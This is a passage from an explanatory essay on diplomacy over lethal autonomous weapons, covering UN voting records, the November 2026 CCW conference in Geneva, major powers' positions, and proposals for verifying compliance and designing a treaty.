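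The Netherlands chaired the drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitoring project linked to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, reports that 76 states were ready to negotiate from the draft by September 2026. Seventy of them belong to the CCW and make up a majority of its members. The ICRC also called the draft a strong enough basis for a binding agreement.

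A larger group of 130 states has at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW. Opinion was more evenly divided among the countries most involved in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most in March 2026, 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not support one and five had no declared position.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes some weeks before the full Assembly does. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

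| | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opposed in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* gives the 2023 committee result, lists the countries that opposed it, and includes China among those that abstained. The committee totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly figures for those years come from the UN's records of the final votes.

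Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a total that matches none of these six votes. The total is probably the committee's result from autumn 2026, because the Assembly had already put the subject on that session's agenda.

Small changes in the totals mean little, since they depend partly on which countries are present. In 2024, five countries that had missed the committee vote raised the total from 161 to 166. The American change of position matters more. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third, according to the newsletter Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*. The third resolution was mild, asking CCW members to finish the draft elements ["with a view to future negotiations"](UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

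General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but these votes show that most governments want an agreement and that the opponents include the states that would have to give up the most.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. According to campaigners, the United States and Russia had already weakened the draft in September. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

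According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the talks, objecting to letting the European Union speak as an observer. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the changes of wording are easy to follow:

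1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
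4. Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

The experts will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the consensus rule let one determined opponent prevail over them.

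### What the main powers want

The governments' own papers and speeches explain their positions better than the accounts of that week do.

| | Earlier official position | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law is enough, with voluntary standards added | Five years of talks on a non-binding text |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and defence interests deserve equal weight | No "negotiations" |
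| China | Ban a narrowly defined class of "unacceptable" weapons | Not among the states that diplomats and campaigners named as blocking a treaty |
| Britain | Existing law is enough | An instrument of undecided legal status |
| France | Rule out weapons outside all human control, regulate others | The same, or a partly binding text |
| Germany | Rule out weapons outside all human control, regulate others | An "international instrument" |

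American opposition to binding rules predates the Trump administration. In 2023 the Biden administration promoted a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and many allies endorsed it. The Trump administration has objected more broadly. It voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI in 2025, warning of a path towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

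China supports a ban on only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper described them as impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond human expectations. A 2022 paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time. Hardly any army would want the unacceptable kind, and China could sign a ban on these terms while keeping every drone it is known to have.

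Press accounts of the French and German positions differ but are compatible, because a proposal that leaves an instrument's legal status open suits governments that disagree about that status. A Human Rights Watch official told Reuters before the conference that Britain, France and Germany were proposing such an instrument. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a later Politico report that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, Germany backed an "international instrument", and Britain resisted binding rules.

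France and Germany agree on the substance in their official papers. In 2022 they joined five other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The French defence minister said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Neither government has made a binding treaty a condition of agreement, and the proposal would not require them to give up any weapon they are known to have ordered.

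The UN has joined the ICRC in asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A ban on those that target people could affect weapons that armies actually want.

### How could anyone check?

Since a drone's autonomy may be only a software setting, an inspector would have to read the code to find it. Few armies would allow that, because the inspector could also learn from the code how to deceive the drone. Even if one did, it could load different software after the inspector left.

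Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who warned about clashes between swarms, proposed a way round this in 2013. They would check how armies had used their weapons instead of what the weapons could do:

1. The control station keeps a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Altering even one detail of the record would produce a different hash.
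3. The army promptly sends the hash to an international body. Nobody can reconstruct the record from it, so the army gives away no secrets.
4. If an attack later looks suspicious, inspectors ask for that record and check that it matches the hash.

Inspectors could also examine the records of a random fraction *f* of all attacks. If *k* of the attacks broke the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If inspectors examined 5% of records, they would have a 23% chance of catching an army that broke the rules five times and a 92% chance of catching one that did so fifty times. The lower chance of catching a few violations matters less than it may seem to, because a handful of illegal attacks would rarely decide a war.

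The scheme's main weakness is that its calculation assumes the army records every attack honestly. A hash proves that nobody changed a record after sending the code, but it cannot prove that the record was true or that no attacks are missing. Jamming makes the problem worse because an army has most reason to let a drone act alone when the radio link fails, which is also when the drone cannot send a record home. The records would also appear to be in order if an operator approved a target every two seconds without looking.

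Other proposals rely on evidence that outsiders can see. A treaty could limit where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target, as the ICRC recommends, and investigators could check for violations using wreckage, video and witness accounts. If drones repeatedly killed people on foot where jamming had cut every radio link, investigators could suspect autonomous targeting even without inspecting the software, although people might have been steering the drones through fibre-optic cables.

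In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, proposed a more modest agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near those of other countries. It would be modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. States could verify much of it by watching each other. It would address the danger of accidental clashes but would not keep autonomous weapons out of a war.

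No proposal deals well with an army that obeys the rules in peacetime and installs new software on the first day of a war. Until one does, a democracy that joins a ban will want to keep the ability to respond. The landmine treaty managed without intrusive inspections, relying on reports from members and on researchers from the campaign to ban mines. That approach suits mines better than software because mines stay in the ground, where investigators can find them.

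### A strong treaty without the main powers, or a weak one with them?

Campaigners increasingly want to leave the CCW. Løvold argues that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. These states could gather willing governments to write a treaty that nobody can veto, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), expects that choice to depend on whether the next two years of CCW talks achieve anything.

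Both kinds of agreement exist for landmines, so they can be compared directly. The United States, Russia and China accepted the CCW's 1996 rules, which only restrict how they use mines. None of the three has joined the 1997 ban, which forbids mines altogether. The ban led countries to destroy far more of their stockpiles and nearly ended the legal trade. Russia's acceptance of the weaker rules achieved little in Ukraine, where investigators have accused its forces of laying mines and booby traps in ways that those rules forbid.

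A ban can also affect companies in countries that reject it. In 2016 the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs, citing falling orders and political difficulties, although the United States had not joined the treaty against them. The treaty had no effect on Russian state factories. People who fear that public opposition handicaps democracies can use this as an argument against a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, since its pressure would fall mainly on companies that answer to Western customers and investors.

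In 2025 it became clear that the weaker rules can still bind countries that leave the ban. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it but are still subject to the 1996 restrictions on how they lay mines. The CCW also produced a ban in 1995, on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China accepted it before any army had used such lasers widely. They had little need for the weapon, and the ban left them free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

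An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start with countries like the seven that sponsored the Geneva proposal, none of which is a leading maker of attack drones. It could protect civilians by discouraging sales and making it shameful to use machines that hunt people. It would have little effect on a war between NATO and Russia or between the United States and China. If Germany joined, its brigade in Lithuania might have to rely on drones that break off their attacks when jamming cuts contact. The votes on landmines suggest that Poland and the Baltic states would refuse to join, or leave when the danger grew.

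An agreement that includes the main powers is more valuable for preventing accidental war, provided it contains limits they can observe. Rules on how armed drones approach foreign ships would be worth having even if they were not binding. A binding ban on weapons "completely outside human control" would be worth much less, because every government involved could sign it without changing its weapons programs. Such a ban would also make it harder for campaigners to persuade anyone that another treaty was necessary.

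The 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas suggests a compromise for countries that face an armed adversary. Many states joined it but reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first. During the Second World War, the main powers held large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefields of Europe. Fear of retaliation was probably a large part of the reason, since Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

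A similar right of reply would suit voters who oppose using autonomous weapons first but would accept them in response, and it would let Poland or Finland join a ban without relying on Russian restraint. Most later humanitarian treaties omit such a right because civilians need protection whichever side breaks the rules first. A right of reply would also require states to establish who used the weapons first. Soldiers know when someone has used gas, but a government that wanted to release its own autonomous drones could claim that the enemy's drones were already choosing their own targets, and nobody could quickly prove it wrong.
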